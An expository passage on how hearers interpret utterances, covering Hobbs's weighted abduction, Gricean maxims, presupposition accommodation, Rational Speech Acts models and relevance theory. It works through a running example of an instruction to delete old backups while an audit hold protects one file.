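A reading can also fail when there is nothing in it to contradict. Hobbs imagines two parents talking in a playground. One remarks that the other's son, Johnny, is certainly acting up today, and Johnny's mother replies, "Boys will be boys." To avoid complications with plurals and tense, Hobbs shortens the reply to "A boy is a boy" and gives it three possible readings:

- She is talking about a particular boy, whom she hasn't identified, and says that he is a boy.
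- She is stating the general truth that anything that is a boy is a boy.
- She is talking about the typical member of a class that includes Johnny, and "being a boy" stands for misbehaving.

Everyone takes her to mean that boys misbehave. But if the hearer considers only the content, Hobbs ranks that reading last and the one about an unidentified boy first. Connecting boyhood with misbehaviour requires an extra assumption, while accepting that a boy is a boy requires none.

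When the hearer can prove the whole sentence from shared knowledge, the sentence adds no new information, and this reading gets a perfect score under the scoring scheme.

Repetition can make the right reading simpler. Hobbs, in *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, considers the directions "Go down First Street. Follow First Street to A Street." A driver who took these as successive instructions would go down First Street and then have to follow it again. But going down a street to some point is a way of following it to that point, so the hearer can merge the two sentences into one trip, with the second giving its end point. Repetition is a sign of misfit when everything in the utterance is already in the common ground.

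This kind of misfit can change which reading of the backups order is plausible. Suppose the user had watched the hearer delete the February and March backups the day before. Reading B would leave nothing to delete, so the order would be pointless unless the user also wanted January deleted. The hearer would then have evidence for that reading, although the agreement about the audit would still count against it.

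### Explaining why the speaker said it

Hobbs sums up Norvig and Wilensky's main objection as a disagreement about what the hearer has to explain. The 1988 method was to find the best explanation of why a sentence would be true, and Hobbs and colleagues still defined interpretation that way in 1993. In the opposing view, the hearer has to explain what the speaker was trying to accomplish by saying the sentence.

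Hobbs also credits "Boys will be boys" to Norvig and Wilensky's 1990 paper, which makes the general objection but doesn't contain the example. Norvig and Wilensky describe understanding as a chain of inferences. The hearer works out what the words represent and directly imply, infers that the speaker intended the hearer to believe it, accepts whatever part fits the hearer's own beliefs, and acts accordingly. They add that a good model should be able to skip most of these steps in ordinary cases.

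Hobbs accepts that the hearer must explain the act of speaking, and replies that this explanation has the content inside it:

intentional account = goal(speaker, cognize(hearer, informational account)).

"Cognize" covers believing, considering and any other way of taking something in. The hearer looks for the simplest explanation that covers both the content and the act of saying it, so a reading that is complex by itself can be part of the simplest explanation overall.

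For Johnny's mother, his explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. She wants the other parent to believe that she isn't responsible for Johnny's misbehaviour.
2. She therefore wants the other parent to believe that Johnny can't help misbehaving.
3. Johnny can't help being a boy, so it would be enough if being a boy implied misbehaving.
4. She therefore wants to convey that being a boy implies misbehaving.
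5. "A boy is a boy" can be taken to mean this, so she says it.

The mother chooses her words to serve an aim, but the other parent hears only the words and has to infer the aim from them. Hobbs argues that the literal readings don't readily explain why she spoke.

He assigns no numbers to these steps, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose that each assumption adds points and the hearer prefers the reading with the lowest total. The literal content adds 0 points and the content about misbehaviour adds 3. Assuming some purpose for stating a tautology adds 8, while assuming that a parent wants to avoid blame adds only 2. The literal reading has the lower score on content alone, but when the hearer has to explain the whole event, it totals 8 and the reading about misbehaviour totals 5.

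Grice had reached a similar view of tautologies in *Logic and Conversation*. He proposed that cooperative speakers normally follow certain maxims, including giving as much information as the conversation requires, not saying what they believe to be false, and being relevant. A speaker can flout a maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice. "War is war" gives no information, so a hearer who still takes the speaker to be cooperative looks for an informative meaning. Grice added that to find it, the hearer must explain why the speaker chose this particular tautology, which is very close to what Hobbs asks for. The other two maxims roughly match the other kinds of misfit. A speaker who is being ironic flouts the maxim against saying false things, and one who abruptly changes the subject flouts the maxim of relevance.

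Hobbs regards Grice's contextual inferences as abductive steps. In his version of one of Grice's examples, someone asks how John is doing in his new job at the bank, and another person answers that John likes his colleagues and hasn't embezzled any money yet. People assume that a new employee hasn't embezzled anything, so the remark makes sense only if both speakers know that John is dishonest.

Grice and Hobbs differ on how the hearer notices a problem with the literal reading. A hearer can see that a literal reading violates Grice's maxims before thinking of a better one. In Hobbs's scheme, the literal reading fails only if another reading scores better, so a hearer who can't think of another accepts it with no sign that it is defective. Hobbs's scheme gives more help in finding a better reading, because the hearer can use rules about goals and their causes to work back from the words to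 a purpose.

Hobbs gives several reasons not to drop the informational account and ask only what the speaker intended. The hearer can't observe the speaker's plan, and the content of the words is often the best evidence of it. Being told that "coin copier" means whatever the speaker intends doesn't help us interpret the phrase, because we still need to know how coins and copiers could be related. Some hearers also care little about the speaker's plan, such as a spy who wants to learn technical details about a machine from a technician's casual remark.

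The two accounts also inform each other. Hobbs planned to show this with an example from Johanna Moore and Martha Pollack: "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House bill 1711." A hearer who knows the bill can see why Bush's support for big business would lead to a veto, and so can tell that the speaker is giving evidence for a prediction. A hearer who doesn't know the bill but sees that the speaker is giving evidence can infer that the bill is bad for big business.

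### What the apprentice wanted

A reading can be true and informative but useless to the speaker. Barbara Grosz collected dialogues in which an expert, typing messages from another room, guided an apprentice through repairing an air compressor. In one that Hobbs analyses, the expert tells the apprentice to tighten a bolt with a ratchet wrench, and she asks, "What's a ratchet wrench?" The expert tells her that it's between the wheel puller and the box wrenches, rather than giving a definition, which would have been a literal answer.

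Hobbs explains the question in two stages. The informational account requires a proof that the apprentice wants to know what a ratchet wrench is. The proof uses the rule that someone who has a goal also wants whatever is necessary for reaching it. Using a tool requires knowing where it is, which requires knowing what it is. The expert already knows that the apprentice wants to use the wrench, because he has just told her to. It follows that she wants to know where it is and therefore what it is. This proof requires no assumptions, and from it the expert can see that she needs to know where the wrench is.

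The intentional account starts from the fact that she asked. She wants the expert to know that she would like an answer, so that he will give her one and she will know what the wrench is. None of these steps is certain, since people who know what we want don't always help us. Hobbs attaches to each uncertain step a condition that the hearer has to assume, and his proof contains seven of these conditions. The proof ends at her desire to know what the wrench is, which the informational account has already explained.

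The proof alone doesn't determine whether the answer should be a definition or a location. Hobbs uses one unexplained term for knowing what something is, and says that this dodges a complex problem. The expert's answer is better because it helps her find the wrench, which is closer to her aim of using it. But it works only if she can recognise a wheel puller.

The same issue arises when someone says "It's cold in here" to ask for a window to be closed. Hobbs and colleagues denied that this was a counterexample to their method, because the hearer also considers the speaker's interests. But in 1988 they had no rules for working out those interests.

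Rules like those for the wrench would help fill the gap. Closing the window makes the room warmer, someone who is cold wants to be warmer, and telling another person may lead them to close it. With slightly different assumptions, though, the same rules lead the listener to turn up the heating or fetch a jumper instead. A wine merchant who says the same words approvingly in a cellar doesn't want anyone to do anything.

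### Does the cheapest reading still win?

In one sense, Hobbs's reply keeps the principle. The hearer still chooses the explanation with the lowest total cost, but now has more to explain. This addition follows from Hobbs's view that an intelligent agent has to make sense of everything it perceives, including the fact that someone is speaking.

But much of the choice now depends on assumptions about the speaker's plan. This does little harm in the wrench dialogue, because the apprentice's goal is already common ground and the expert doesn't have to assume it. In the playground example, Hobbs starts from the mother's wish to avoid blame, but she might only want to close an awkward subject, and an empty remark does that well. If the cost of assuming this purpose is 4 instead of 8, the literal reading totals 4 and is preferred to the reading about misbehaviour, which still totals 5. The other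 parent's complaint gives her a reason both to excuse Johnny and to change the subject, so the context doesn't clearly favour either cost.

She may also want to do both. Norvig and Wilensky discuss a man who is wondering about lunch when it starts to rain. He runs into a restaurant, presumably both to eat and to keep dry. As they understand the 1988 method, it would choose only one of these explanations because it treats them as mutually exclusive. A hearer who looks for the single simplest plan could make the same mistake about a speaker.

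The backups example shows how sensitive the result can be to a single estimate. Reading B scored 1 because we assumed a probability of 1/2 that the user thought the January exception too obvious to mention. For a user who nearly always spells out exceptions, 1/16 might be a better estimate, which would raise B's score to 4. Reading A would also score 4, and reading C would have the lowest score, 3, making it the most probable of the three at 50 per cent, with A and B at 25 per cent each. The words, the files and the agreement are the same in both calculations, so the hearer most needs to know how this user normally gives orders.

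## Changing the reading or changing the common ground

A hearer who notices that the easiest reading clashes with the common ground has to decide what to give up. In the backups example, choosing reading B means giving up the widest meaning of "the old backups", choosing C means giving up the agreement about January, and choosing A means giving up the belief that the user remembers it. Philosophers and linguists have written most about changing the common ground, usually in cases where nobody minds the change.

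### Going along with the speaker

David Lewis stated the standard rule in 1979, and von Fintel quotes it. When someone says something that is acceptable only if the participants presuppose *P*, and they don't already presuppose it, they start to do so, other things being equal and within certain limits. Roberts explains in *Accommodation in a language game* that this rule was one case of Lewis's wider idea that conversation is like a game in which the score tends to change so that whatever the players do counts as correct play.

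Some critics thought this looked like magic and suspected that a theory needing it so often must be wrong. Von Fintel replies that they have the timing wrong. In an example from Stalnaker, Phoebe says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her cat at the vet. Her listeners didn't know that she had a cat, and she knew this. But the fact that she has a cat needs to be common ground only when they add what she said to the common ground, which happens after she has spoken. By then they can see that she takes the cat for granted, and they can do the same. Similarly, nobody can tell whom the word "I" refers to until somebody is speaking.

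Von Fintel answers the charge of magic by arguing that people control the common ground, since it consists of their own attitudes. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. Acting as if a flat tyre were fine won't repair it, but someone who starts organising dinner for eight undecided conference-goers becomes their leader if nobody objects. Thomason holds that hearers should adjust the record of the conversation to remove obstacles to the plans they detect in the other person.

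According to von Fintel, hearers go along with a new presupposition when they have no opinion on the matter and trust the speaker to know, or when they think it too unimportant to interrupt for. Both reasons probably apply to Phoebe's cat. Neither applies to the end of the January hold, because the hearer has already agreed to the opposite and a mistake could spoil an audit. Lewis's rule covers an assumption that is missing from the common ground, whereas reading C replaces one that is already there.

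Thomason's principle doesn't settle the matter either. The hold is an obstacle only to a plan that includes deleting January, and the hearer doesn't yet know whether the user has such a plan. The kind of hold also matters. If it is only an agreement between two colleagues, the user may be able to end it just by saying so. If an auditor requires the file, the hold is more like the flat tyre.

Sometimes a willing hearer can't accommodate. Roberts discusses Saul Kripke's example "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too", said when nobody has mentioned any other diner. Everyone would accept that other people are dining in New York, but "too" requires a particular person whom the conversation has already brought up, and the hearer can't change what people said earlier. For the same reason, a hearer who gets the order "Archive that one too" with no earlier context can only ask which one.

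### Linking before adding

In 1992, Rob van der Sandt proposed an order for the hearer's options. He treated presuppositions much like pronouns, which refer back to something already mentioned. In "If Tom has a dog, his dog will need feeding", the hearer can link "his dog" to the dog in the first clause, so they don't have to assume that Tom owns one. The hearer adds the missing information only when there is no suitable link. They also reject any result that is inconsistent or uninformative.

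Scontras and Tonhauser (2025), in *Projection without lexically-specified presupposition*, explain that on this theory hearers normally add a presupposition to the common ground as a whole. They add it inside part of the sentence only if adding it to the common ground would cause an inconsistency or disrupt the links between expressions. In "Tom isn't walking his dog, because he hasn't got one", for example, adding the presupposition that Tom has a dog to the common ground would contradict the second half. The hearer therefore adds it inside the negation, and takes the first half to mean that it isn't true that Tom has a dog and is walking it.

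The ordering favours reading B of "Delete the old backups". The hearer knows all the files, so the phrase can link either to the three oldest or to February and March alone. Deleting all three would violate the hold, so only the second link is acceptable, and the common ground does not change. But if the user had said "Delete *all* the old backups", the smaller set would no longer fit the words. The larger set would still conflict with the hold, and the ordering has no step for removing anything from the common ground.

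Scontras and Tonhauser object that hearers can seldom follow the preferred route. They cite Jennifer Spenader's study of verbs such as "know", which normally presuppose that what follows is true. In 81 of her 109 naturally occurring examples, the hearer had to accommodate that presupposition. This is a problem for a theory that treats accommodation as a repair, but less of one for von Fintel, who thinks speakers can rely on accommodation whenever hearers are likely to go along.

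### Recognising an assumption without accepting it

In *Enlightened Update*, Thomason, Stone and DeVault describe presuppositions as private commitments that the speaker expects the hearer to recognise. Someone who says "I have to pick up my cat" intends to report an errand, and that intention includes a belief that there is a cat. The hearer doesn't have to share this belief beforehand, as long as they can recognise it from the words and from what both people already know.

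To recognise the speaker's intention, the hearer looks for the lowest-cost explanation of the whole utterance, including its grammar, what its words refer to and what the speaker must believe. Thomason and colleagues build on the abductive method of Hobbs and Stickel to model this search. In one version of their program, they set the costs by machine learning from thousands of example utterances. After finding the best explanation, the hearer can usually accept the speaker's background belief without difficulty. Thomason and colleagues call the resulting change to the conversation "enlightened update".

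Critics had called the timing-based defence an ad hoc way to save the common-ground theory. Von Fintel replied that there are two levels of rules. A sentence requires its presuppositions to be common ground, while a speaker only needs good reason to think that the hearers will add them in time.

For instructions, the more useful part of their account is the distinction between recognising a commitment and accepting it. A hearer can work out that the user believes the hold is over and still believe that it isn't. The hearer can then say "I thought the audit was still going on", which would make little sense if understanding the order already meant accepting its assumptions. Lewis's rule goes directly to acceptance.

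### Which presumption gives way

Macagno and Capone (2016), in *Uncommon ground*, explain how a hearer might choose what to give up. In their account, ordinary interpretation relies on presumptions, which are conclusions we accept unless there is evidence against them. When two presumptions conflict, the hearer follows the stronger one, meaning the one less open to exceptions in the context.

Their main example is a restaurant sign with the words "Thank you for not smoking." We normally thank people for something they have done, but a customer who has just walked in hasn't yet had a chance to smoke or refrain. Macagno and Capone consider several explanations of this conflict:

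- The author of the sign is unreasonable. But we presume that speakers are reasonable.
- The author doesn't expect customers to share the assumption. But people who take something for granted usually expect others to share it.
- The author doesn't realise that the assumption is new to customers. But the author knows that they haven't had the choice yet.
- The author doesn't know how presupposition works. But speakers usually know how their language works.
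- The author is making a polite request and offering thanks to those who comply. No stronger presumption conflicts with this.

Customers therefore take the sign as a request rather than as thanks for something already done, though its wording has not changed.

In the backups example, the hearer presumes that a phrase covers everything it normally covers, that an agreement stands until someone ends it, and that people remember what they have agreed. The first presumption is probably the weakest, because people often leave out obvious exceptions, and giving it up leads to reading B. But if the audit was due to finish last month, the presumption that the agreement still stands is weaker than usual, and reading C becomes more attractive. If the user looks after hundreds of such holds, the presumption that they remember this one is weaker, and reading A becomes more attractive.

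Macagno and Capone give no scale for measuring strength, so two careful hearers could rank the same presumptions differently. They supply questions for testing the winner, including how much better it is than its rivals and whether to continue the dialogue before drawing a conclusion. The 1988 version of weighted abduction had nothing comparable.

### What the speaker could have said instead

The user's choice of words is also evidence. Someone who wanted January deleted despite the hold could have said "Delete all the old backups", so the missing "all" counts against reading C. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's Rational Speech Acts model (2012) can be used to calculate how much such a choice should count. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener.

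Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, write the model as three equations. Warstadt (2022), in *Presupposition Triggering Reflects Pragmatic Reasoning About Utterance Utility*, includes a cost for each utterance, which gives:

L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) · P(*s*)

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(λ · [log L₀(*s* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *s*) · P(*s*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

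- *u* is an utterance and *s* is a state of affairs that the speaker may want to convey.
- ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is literally true of *s*, and 0 if it isn't. For an order, we can read "true" as "fits".
- P(*s*) is the prior, the probability of *s* before anyone speaks.
- L₀ is the literal listener, who rules out the states that don't fit the words and does nothing else.
- S₁ is the speaker, who prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the right state.
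- L₁ is the pragmatic listener, who asks which state would have led the speaker to choose these words.
- λ is the speaker's rationality. At 0 she picks at random among the utterances that fit, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best one.
- cost(*u*) is the trouble of saying *u*. It falls on the speaker, unlike the prices in weighted abduction, which the hearer pays for assumptions.
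- ∝ means "is proportional to", so each line still has to be scaled until its probabilities add up to 1.

For the backups, we can begin with readings B and C. In the earlier figures, B's assumption had a probability of 1/2 and C's had 1/8, a ratio of four to one, so the prior that the hold stands is 0.8. The user can say "Delete the old backups", which fits both readings, or "Delete all the old backups", which fits only C. We assume that the literal listener starts with no preference between the readings, that λ is 1, and that both utterances take the same effort.

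1. On hearing the shorter form, the literal listener gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each. On hearing "all", this listener is certain of C.
2. A speaker who means B can only use the shorter form. A speaker who means C compares 1/2 with 1, and so uses the shorter form with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
3. On hearing the shorter form, the pragmatic listener gives B a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and C a weight of 0.2 × 1/3 = 1/15. These weights are in the ratio 12 to 1, so B gets 12/13 and C gets 1/13.

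The missing "all" therefore raises the probability of B from 80 to about 92 per cent. Its absence is weaker evidence if "all" is inconvenient to include, for example because the user is choosing from a menu of short commands. If including "all" takes *c* more effort than using the shorter form, a speaker who means C uses the shorter form with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + e^−*c*).

| Setting | How often a speaker who means C omits "all" | B | C |
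|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1/3 | 12/13 (92%) | 1/13 (8%) |
| "All" costs 0.69 more | 1/2 | 8/9 (89%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| "All" costs 1.39 more | 2/3 | 6/7 (86%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| "All" costs too much ever to use | 1 | 4/5 (80%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Equal costs, with λ raised to 4 | 1/17 | 68/69 (99%) | 1/69 (1%) |

In the fourth row, the listener's belief returns to the prior, because leaving out a word that nobody would use is not evidence. In the last row, the speaker is very careful, so not mentioning January is much stronger evidence.

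If the literal listener also starts with a probability of 0.8 for B, instead of treating B and C as equally likely, a speaker who means C expects the shorter form to mislead and uses it only one time in six. The probability of B then rises to 96 per cent. The result also depends on which alternatives we list. A speaker who means B could have said "Delete the old backups except January". If speakers were as willing to use that phrase as the other two, and the literal listener treated B and C as equally likely, they would use the shorter form equally often for B and C, and B would fall back to 80 per cent. The exception takes longer to say than "all", which is some reason to expect B to stay above 80 per cent, but the example requires a judgement about how strongly speakers avoid longer phrases.

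### Working out what the speaker takes for granted

In this calculation, a user who has lifted the hold knows that the listener might not realise it. But she might think they both know it is over. She would then expect "the old backups" to identify the three files, so she would have no reason to prefer the longer form and would use the shorter form half the time. This lowers the chance of B from 12/13 to 8/9. To allow for this, the listener has to infer both the state the speaker wants to convey and the background she assumes.

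Qing, Goodman and Lassiter (2016), in *A rational speech-act model of projective content*, built a listener who does both. Let *K* be the context that the speaker assumes, meaning the set of states compatible with what she takes to be common ground. Let *Q* be the question under discussion and *Q*(*s*) the answer to it in state *s*. The speaker now judges an utterance by whether it would lead a literal listener who already accepts *K* to the right answer, and the pragmatic listener infers *s* and *K* together:

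S(*u* | *s*, *K*, *Q*) ∝ P(*u*) · L₀(*Q*(*s*) | *u*, *K*, *Q*)^α

L(*s*, *K* | *u*, *Q*) ∝ P(*s*) · P(*K*) · S(*u* | *s*, *K*, *Q*)

Here α has the same role as λ, P(*u*) is higher for utterances with fewer content words, and P(*K*) is the prior probability that the speaker assumes context *K*.

In their example, Bob asks whether John smokes and Alice replies, "John did not stop smoking." Most people would conclude that he used to smoke and still does. Taken literally, though, her answer only rules out that he smoked and quit, so he may have always smoked, never smoked, or recently started.

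Qing and colleagues reach the usual conclusion in stages. If the listener doesn't infer the context, the three possibilities are equally likely. Inferring it barely changes this if every context is equally probable beforehand. They then assign higher prior probability to contexts that someone could build from simple observations about John's past or present. It would be strange to take for granted that John has either started or stopped without knowing which, so the possibility that he recently started is almost ruled out.

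Bob's question breaks the remaining tie between "always smoked" and "never smoked". "Never smoked" fits Alice's words best if she and Bob already take it for granted that John doesn't smoke now, but then Bob's question would already be answered and she would have no reason to speak. If she takes it for granted that John smoked in the past, her words do answer the question. Bob therefore infers that she is assuming this, and if he also trusts her to be right about it, he concludes that John used to smoke.

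Warstadt extends this to assumptions that no particular word triggers. Hardly anyone is an Olympic sprinter, so saying that Tom isn't one would normally be pointless. The remark is much more useful if the speaker takes Tom to be an athlete, and in Warstadt's model, listeners infer this. But it would be even more useful if Tom had an Olympic medal or an appointment with a famous orthopaedic surgeon, and listeners don't infer either. Warstadt suggests that they prefer assumptions that were already likely.

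Warstadt also finds a questionable prediction in the earlier model. The model predicts that if Bob had asked whether John smoked in the past, the same answer would suggest just as strongly that John doesn't smoke now. A higher prior for contexts that include facts about the past might remove the symmetry, since such facts may more often be common ground.

Neither paper tested its model on people, but Scontras and Tonhauser tested a related one. They call *K* the speaker's private assumptions because the listener doesn't know them. Participants read a story that ended with a sentence such as "Cole doesn't know that Charley speaks Spanish" and rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that Charley speaks Spanish. Charley lived in Mexico in some versions and in Korea in others.

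In the first experiment, with 873 participants, ratings were about 0.35 higher after "doesn't know" than after "doesn't think", and about 0.16 higher when the background made the content likely. It made no measurable difference whether the story was about what Cole believed or what Charley spoke. In the second experiment, with 327 participants, the researchers made the question much more prominent, and ratings were 0.14 higher when it concerned Cole's belief. This effect wasn't significant for "doesn't know" on its own. Both experiments used only two contents, Charley's Spanish and whether a man named Jackson ran ten miles, so they support the model's general direction more than its exact numbers.

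### "Some of the marbles sank"

Sometimes an utterance is so odd that the listener should doubt their knowledge of the situation. Suppose Max throws fifteen marbles into the water and an observer reports, "Some of the marbles sank." We usually infer "not all" from "some", because a speaker who knew all the marbles had sunk would have said so. Because marbles nearly always sink, the basic model predicts that listeners will still believe all fifteen sank, but most of us would start to wonder what was wrong with the marbles.

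Degen and colleagues tested this prediction. To get priors, they first asked 60 people how many of fifteen objects would sink, break, stick to a wall and so on, for 90 combinations of objects and events. Two other groups of 120 then read the same descriptions with a report from someone who had watched the event. One group estimated how many objects were affected, and the other rated how likely it was that none, up to half, more than half or all of them were affected.

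The priors had far less influence than the basic model predicted. When the expected number of affected objects rose by one, the estimate after a "some" report rose by only 0.18. Participants thought it unlikely that all fifteen were affected, even for events that people had thought almost certain. After remarks that gave no number, such as "Typical", their answers followed the priors closely, so they hadn't ignored what they knew about marbles.

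To explain this, Degen and colleagues added a variable *w*, for "wonky". If the world is normal, the listener uses the usual prior. If it is wonky, the listener gives that up and treats every number from 0 to 15 as equally likely. The literal listener and the speaker in the model take whichever prior applies as common ground, and the pragmatic listener infers which one it is:

L₁(*s*, *w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *s*, *w*) · P(*s* | *w*) · P(*w*)

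Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of all fifteen marbles sinking is 0.99, with the rest spread over 1 to 14. After "Some of the marbles sank", the basic model with λ at 2 still gives a 98 per cent probability that all of them sank. If the model starts with an even chance that the world is wonky, that probability falls to 36 per cent, and the probability that the world is wonky rises to 64 per cent. Degen and colleagues got their best fit with the same λ and the same starting chance of a wonky world. Allowing for a wonky world reduced the average squared error in the estimated number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15.

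The researchers fitted the model's settings to the same judgements, so a better fit alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment in which sixty new participants rated how normal the objects were. After a "some" report, they rated the objects most abnormal when the event had been very unlikely, least abnormal in the middle range, and more abnormal again when it had been nearly certain. The model had predicted this lopsided U shape without using these ratings.

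The fallback to equal probabilities is crude, as Degen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who learns that the marbles are odd might make a smaller adjustment, or look for a prior that makes sense of the report, such as one for hollow plastic marbles. Their question about the objects also can't show whether participants had revised their view of the marbles, the event, the speaker's beliefs or the speaker's way of talking. This matters a great deal for an instruction, because a hearer who drops the 0.8 for the January hold and treats both possibilities as equal gets a probability of 3/4 for reading B but learns nothing about why the usual expectation might have failed.

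### Blaming the speaker

The speaker may have chosen her words badly. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* (He and Kaiser, 2025) compares versions of the model in which the listener revises the common ground, the estimate of the speaker's rationality, or both. Contrary to earlier findings, utterances of little use didn't always lead to the expected extra inferences, while very useful ones did. More useful utterances also went with higher estimates of the speaker's rationality. In the combined model, lower rationality and lower wonkiness occurred together. This seems reasonable, because a listener who attributes an odd remark to carelessness has less reason to suppose that the world is odd.

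Listeners may also not believe what they hear. In the first experiment by Scontras and Tonhauser, some participants read that Charley lives in Mexico and then read "Charley doesn't speak Spanish". They still gave a substantial probability to his speaking it. In a revised model, the listener compares beliefs before and after the utterance. The new interpretation gets a weight of e^−*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new beliefs depart from the old ones. For someone who was 80 per cent sure that Charley speaks Spanish, a flat denial gets a weight of only 0.2. That would make people very hard to correct, and the revised model still fits some of the sentences poorly.

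Neither carelessness nor disbelief quite describes reading A. A user who has forgotten the hold is choosing her words sensibly, given what she remembers. Like the user who thinks that everyone knows the hold is over, she finds both forms equally clear, and so she uses the shorter one half the time. We can add her to the calculation with the earlier probabilities of 1/2 for B, 1/8 for C and 1/16 for A. After "Delete the old backups", the weights are

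B: 1/2 × 1 = 48/96, C: 1/8 × 1/3 = 4/96, A: 1/16 × 1/2 = 3/96.

B gets 87 per cent, C 7 per cent and A 5 per cent. The earlier calculation, which assumed that users would give this order equally often in all three situations, gave 73, 18 and 9 per cent respectively. In the terms of weighted abduction, the Rational Speech Acts model adds a second penalty to each explanation, based on how surprising the speaker's words would be if that explanation were true. In Hobbs's account, hearers explain why the speaker said what she did, and this penalty is one way to quantify part of that explanation.

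### Where the predictions differ

All these accounts can accept reading B for the original order. They come apart when the user adds "all", which rules B out.

| Account | "Delete the old backups" | "Delete all the old backups" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's rule | B needs no accommodation | The hold lapses, if this falls within the rule's "certain limits" |
| Van der Sandt's ordering | B, by linking to February and March | No acceptable result while the hold stands |
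| Thomason and colleagues | The explanation with the lowest cost | The hearer may see that the user takes the hold to be over without agreeing |
| Macagno and Capone | B, if the wording is the weakest presumption | C or A, depending on whether the agreement or the user's memory is the weaker presumption |
| Rational Speech Acts, with A included | B 87%, C 7%, A 5% | C 73%, A 27% |

Lewis's rule favours reading C here because its purpose is to make what people say acceptable, and it doesn't allow for a speaker who is sincere, clear and mistaken. Macagno and Capone's ranking does allow for one, but the hearer has to decide how reliable her memory is. In the Rational Speech Acts model, the hearer has to express that judgement as a probability. If the chance that she has forgotten is 1/16, there is a 27 per cent chance that the hold still stands after she has said "all". If it is 1/8, the chance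 that the hold still stands rises to 43 per cent.

The word "all" is therefore good evidence that the user wants January deleted, but poor evidence that the hold is over. A hearer who only wants to carry out the order can delete January without choosing between A and C. But a user who has forgotten the hold will want the file back when the auditor asks for it.

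## How far people search before they settle on a reading

Adding up penalties and ranking presumptions both require the hearer to compare several readings, but a person told to delete the old backups may think of only one. Relevance theory has a rule for when a hearer should stop looking, and under it stopping early is usually reasonable. Psychologists have studied whether people who settle on a reading quickly also neglect what the speaker knows, often by giving them instructions and recording where they look.

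### Relevance theory's stopping rule

*Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines an utterance as more relevant to a hearer if it leads to more worthwhile conclusions, and less relevant if those conclusions take more work to reach. In one example, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, and she asks her host what is on the menu. He could truthfully say "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken", or "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46". The second answer is more relevant than the first because it supports all the same conclusions and more. It is also more relevant than the third, which is logically equivalent but makes Mary do arithmetic.

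Wilson and Sperber doubt that hearers calculate relevance as a number. Researchers can measure processing time, but probably not how strongly an utterance suggests a conclusion. On their view, hearers therefore rely on rough comparisons instead of a numerical total like the one minimised in weighted abduction.

By speaking, a person asks for the hearer's attention. Wilson and Sperber argue that this entitles the hearer to presume that the utterance is worth the effort, and that it is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. They derive a two-step procedure from this:

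1. Test possible readings in the order in which they come to mind.
2. Stop when a reading meets your expectations of relevance, or when you abandon those expectations.

The order in which readings come to mind matters because a speaker who wants to be understood has a reason to choose words that bring the intended reading to mind first. The ease with which a reading comes to mind is therefore some evidence that it is correct. This is only true of communication. When a mechanic hears a rattle in an engine, the first cause that comes to mind isn't more likely to be correct just because it came first, since nobody chose the rattle to make its cause easy to guess.

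Wilson and Sperber also argue that an utterance should never have two satisfactory readings. Choosing between two would take the hearer extra effort, and a speaker who could have prevented this would have used different words. They accept that the first satisfactory reading may be wrong, but consider it the best guess a rational hearer can make.

This argument works only if the speaker can predict what will come to the hearer's mind. Abbaschian (2026) notes in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that the shortcut can otherwise produce a reading the speaker didn't intend. For example, a user who has forgotten the January hold can't foresee that the hearer will think of the audit.

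When people work on a task together, though, speakers often predict well how listeners will understand them. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2008) had pairs of people rearrange blocks on puzzle boards. More than half of their descriptions fit more than one object in the relevant part of the board, yet the listeners understood them without difficulty. Speakers left out details only when the task made the other objects unlikely candidates.

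Mistakes are also often easy to correct in conversation. Abbaschian cites a finding by Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) that someone starts to repair a misunderstanding roughly every 1.4 minutes. Stopping the search early is more reasonable when the speaker will soon notice an error and can still undo it, which may not be the case if the error is deleting a file.

### Stopping early or comparing totals

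Hobbs regards relevance theory and his own abductive account as "almost entirely compatible". In relevance theory, as he describes it, the hearer combines an utterance *Q* with background knowledge and tries to draw as many new conclusions as is reasonable. If *P* implies *Q*, the hearer has reason to assume *P*, because it supports every conclusion that *Q* supports and usually more. In abduction, the hearer assumes *P* because it explains *Q*. Hobbs considers this the better justification, but he expects most analyses to carry over from one theory to the other.

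The theories may still disagree about how specific a reading should be. In Stickel's example of the broken watch, weighted abduction can discourage a hearer from guessing that the mainspring has snapped. Relevance theory, as Hobbs describes it, would make that guess attractive because it leads to more conclusions. Wilson and Sperber can reply that false conclusions don't count as benefits, but then the hearer needs some idea of how likely the guess is to be true.

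Relevance theory and accounts that choose the lowest-cost reading also differ in how the hearer searches. To know that a reading has the lowest cost, the hearer has to compare it with its rivals or rule them out some other way, while a hearer who follows relevance theory needs only one satisfactory reading. For "Delete the old backups", the predictions depend on whether the hearer remembers the agreement to keep the January file.

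| What the hearer knows about the hold | Lowest total cost | First satisfactory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about it and thinks of it at once | B, which spares January | B, because A no longer makes sense as a request |
| Knows about it but doesn't think of it | B, if the search covers everything the hearer knows | A, which deletes January |
| Doesn't know about it | A | A |

The two methods differ only in the middle row. The agreement is still common ground there, but the hearer settles on a satisfactory reading before remembering it. We should therefore expect more mistakes when the agreement is old or the hearer is busy. A program with too little time to search all its knowledge would make the same mistake.

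The stopping rule can also hide uncertainty. Once the hearer accepts reading B, they don't need to consider reading C, in which the user has lifted the hold, even if C is almost as likely as B.

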